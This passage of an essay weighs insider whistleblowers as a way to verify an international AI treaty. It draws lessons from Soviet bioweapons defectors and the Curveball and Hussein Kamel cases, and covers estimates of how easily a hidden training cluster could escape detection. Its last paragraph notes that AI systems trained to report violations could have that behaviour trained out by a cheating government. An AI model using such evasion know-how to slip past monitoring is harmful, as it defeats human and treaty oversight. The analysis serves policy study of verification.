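An AI project with 500 informed staff would accumulate 500 person-years each year, so the expected number of reports is 500 ÷ 4,500, or about 0.11 a year. If people decide independently and at a constant rate, the chance of at least one report within *t* years is 1 − e^(−0.11*t*), or about 10 percent in one year and 43 percent in five.

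A staff of 500 is realistic, since Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors in the paper on OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 in the one on Meta's Llama 3, and 1,254 in the one on Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out people who build and maintain data centers, some of whom would notice an undeclared data center.

The calculation is useful mainly for showing how much the result depends on the assumptions. With 50 informed staff instead of 500, the five-year chance falls to about 5 percent. The rate is also very uncertain because it comes from a single event. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for the 500-person project runs from 0.3 to 46 percent a year, and that doesn't include the uncertainty about the figure of 300.

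A constant rate also fits the Soviet history badly. For about 15 years no senior insider defected to the West, but after Pasechnik did, at least two more followed within about four years, as the Soviet system opened up and collapsed. People in the same organization respond to the same fears and opportunities, so the chances that each of 500 employees will report are not independent. Using Biopreparat as the example may also inflate the rate, because historians know a lot about it only because insiders talked, and an equally secret program with no defectors would not appear in the data.

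Insiders would probably report violations at a higher rate in AI than in Biopreparat. Vladimir Pasechnik had to abandon his country to reveal what he knew, while an AI employee might only have to attend a scheduled interview. Many AI researchers can travel and find other jobs, and some may fear the technology they are building. Protection and rewards could persuade others to come forward.

But a government that expected whistleblowers could vet its staff, restrict their travel, watch them, and tell each of them as little as possible. It could also persuade them that a rival was cheating, as the KGB did with Soviet weapons scientists. High pay and patriotism would keep some people quiet without threats.

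A report also has to be convincing enough for another government to act on. If only half of the reports were convincing, the chance of getting a convincing one within five years would fall from 43 to about 24 percent.

### Curveball and Hussein Kamel

The calculation also leaves out people who lie. The best-known false insider account that governments believed was about Iraq, but a defector also helped inspectors uncover a real program there.

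In 1999 an Iraqi engineer whom American intelligence knew as Curveball sought asylum in Germany. He told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in plants mounted on trucks. The Germans passed on reports of his claims but did not let the Americans question him properly. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, presented them to the UN Security Council in February 2003, six weeks before the invasion of Iraq. Searchers found no such plants afterward, and in 2011 Curveball admitted he had made the story up.

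Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run Iraq's weapons programs before he fled to Jordan in August 1995. UN inspectors had already noticed that Iraq had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use. In July 1995, their questioning had pressed the government into admitting that it had an offensive biological program. After Kamel fled, Iraq also admitted that it had filled weapons with biological agents, and led the inspectors to a large collection of documents stored at a chicken farm.

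| | Hussein Kamel | Curveball |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access | UN inspectors questioned him in Jordan within weeks | German officers questioned him, and the Americans worked mostly from their reports |
| Independent corroboration | Import records and Iraq's own documents | Mainly other weak sources, including a defector whom American intelligence had already labeled a fabricator |
| Motive | A family feud and hopes of replacing Saddam | Asylum and, he said later, a wish to bring Saddam down |
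| On-site checks | Inspectors were already working in Iraq | None until February 2003, when inspectors found a wall where he had described trucks driving through |

Kamel and Curveball differed clearly in how much access their questioners had to them and how well their claims could be checked. Both wanted something and hoped to see Saddam fall, so motive does little to distinguish them. The people who questioned Kamel knew the subject and could compare his answers with years of inspection records. The British had a similar advantage with Pasechnik. American analysts knew Curveball mostly from written reports. Satellite images taken before the war showed a wall that contradicted his account, but the analysts dismissed it as Iraqi deception.

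Kamel's case also shows that governments can misuse honest testimony. He told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons, which proved largely right. Before the 2003 invasion, American officials cited his defection as proof that Iraq had hidden a program, but they left out his statement that the weapons had been destroyed. He could not correct them because Saddam's men had killed him in February 1996, within days of his return to Iraq.

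Two features of the AI proposals, anonymous channels and asylum, look riskier after Curveball. Anonymity protects informants but makes it hard to question them, check their careers or notice when their stories change. Baker and colleagues would pay cash only for confirmed claims, but a frightened informant may need asylum long before anyone can confirm what he says. Governments could reduce the temptation to exaggerate by judging the danger to an informant separately from the value of his information.

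### How AI differs from biology

AI chips are dual-use in much the same way as fermenters, because the same chips can train a banned model or run a permitted one. But the draft treaty's limit on training is numerical and applies whatever the developer's purpose. An insider would therefore need to report only the size of a training run, whereas Pasechnik had to convince people of what his institute's work was for. Inspectors could then check the reported size against records and power use.

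The draft's research limits are much closer to the BWC. They ban work that would "materially advance" AI toward superintelligence but allow research on particular applications such as drug discovery. Two teams could run similar experiments for different reasons, and outsiders would have trouble telling which one was breaking the rules. An insider would have to explain the purpose of the work, as Pasechnik and Alibek did.

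The largest AI projects leave bigger physical traces than a germ laboratory. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 top-end chips are hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find sites with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and think that finding fewer than 100 chips could be quite difficult. These estimates use the H100 as their basic unit, an Nvidia chip that cost about $30,000 in 2025.

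By their own figures, a violation could be fairly small. They calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ operations. If the work divided evenly, about 400 chips, costing roughly $12 million, could do it in a month. A cluster of that size is well below what they are confident of detecting. They also estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, so a violation would become easier to hide unless the research ban worked. New methods leave almost no physical trace, and a few researchers with ordinary computers might be enough to develop one.

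Commercial secrecy would cause at least as much trouble as it did in the trilateral process. Pfizer resisted two Russian visits in 1994, even though drug manufacturing was a side issue in that dispute. In AI, inspectors would want to examine the companies' most valuable secrets, and they might work for the companies' main foreign rival. Limits on interview questions would protect those secrets but could also help a cheating state, as managed access did in Russia.

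An AI insider could bring out much better evidence than the Soviet defectors did. The British and Americans relied mainly on what Pasechnik and Alibek remembered. An AI engineer might be able to copy messages, computer code or the log of a training run, and a verifier could compare these with a data center's records. But people can forge files, so investigators would still need to question the engineer and inspect the machines.

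The strongest evidence would often be dangerous to share. Sharing a copy of a banned model, for example, would prove that the model existed but would also spread it. Baker and colleagues would therefore not protect informants who transferred models, data or code outside specially secured systems. This rule is sensible, but many informants would have to rely on memory as a result, much as Pasechnik did.

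### Do insiders matter more for AI?

The case for relying more on insiders is strongest for limits on AI research. Satellites cannot detect a new method for training models more efficiently, and chip records may look normal while a small team develops one. The people who know about the work are therefore likely to be the only early source of evidence.

Relatively few people can do this work, which also helps. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom only hundreds are critical to the most advanced systems. Foreign governments could keep track of many of them through publications and job changes. If several well-known researchers stopped publishing and moved to the same remote town, somebody would probably notice.

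Insiders may matter less for monitoring large AI training runs than they did for biological weapons. The chips are expensive, come from a few factories, and need a lot of electricity. The Soviet program had no equivalent bottleneck. If governments could track most of the chips and check how they were used, they could detect violations without waiting for an employee to come forward. But many of the methods for checking chips still need years of work, and until they are ready, an agreement would have to rely more on whistleblowers and inspectors.

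Insider testimony can also take too long to confirm. Fifteen months passed between Pasechnik's defection and the first site visit. A developer could finish a banned training run in much less time and copy the resulting model elsewhere. Finke suggests requiring only four months' notice to leave an agreement, partly because one company had completed a large data center in about that time. A report that took a year to confirm might still justify penalties, but it would probably come too late to stop the run.

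The proposals therefore rely on insiders most where their claims would be hardest to check. Inspectors can look for a hidden data center that someone reports, but if the report is that six people have discovered a banned training method, there may be little to find except those people's notes and accounts. A fabricator like Curveball could do the most damage in such a case, and a government could most easily dismiss an honest witness.

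Automation could weaken every scheme that relies on staff as informants, because a secret project would need fewer people as AI systems take over programming and research. Baker and colleagues expect that some humans would remain as managers, data center workers and overseers. They also suggest requiring developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Scher and Thiergart point out that nobody can yet make models follow such rules reliably, and that a government intent on cheating could train the behavior out. However, the government would need people to do this retraining, and they would know about the violation.
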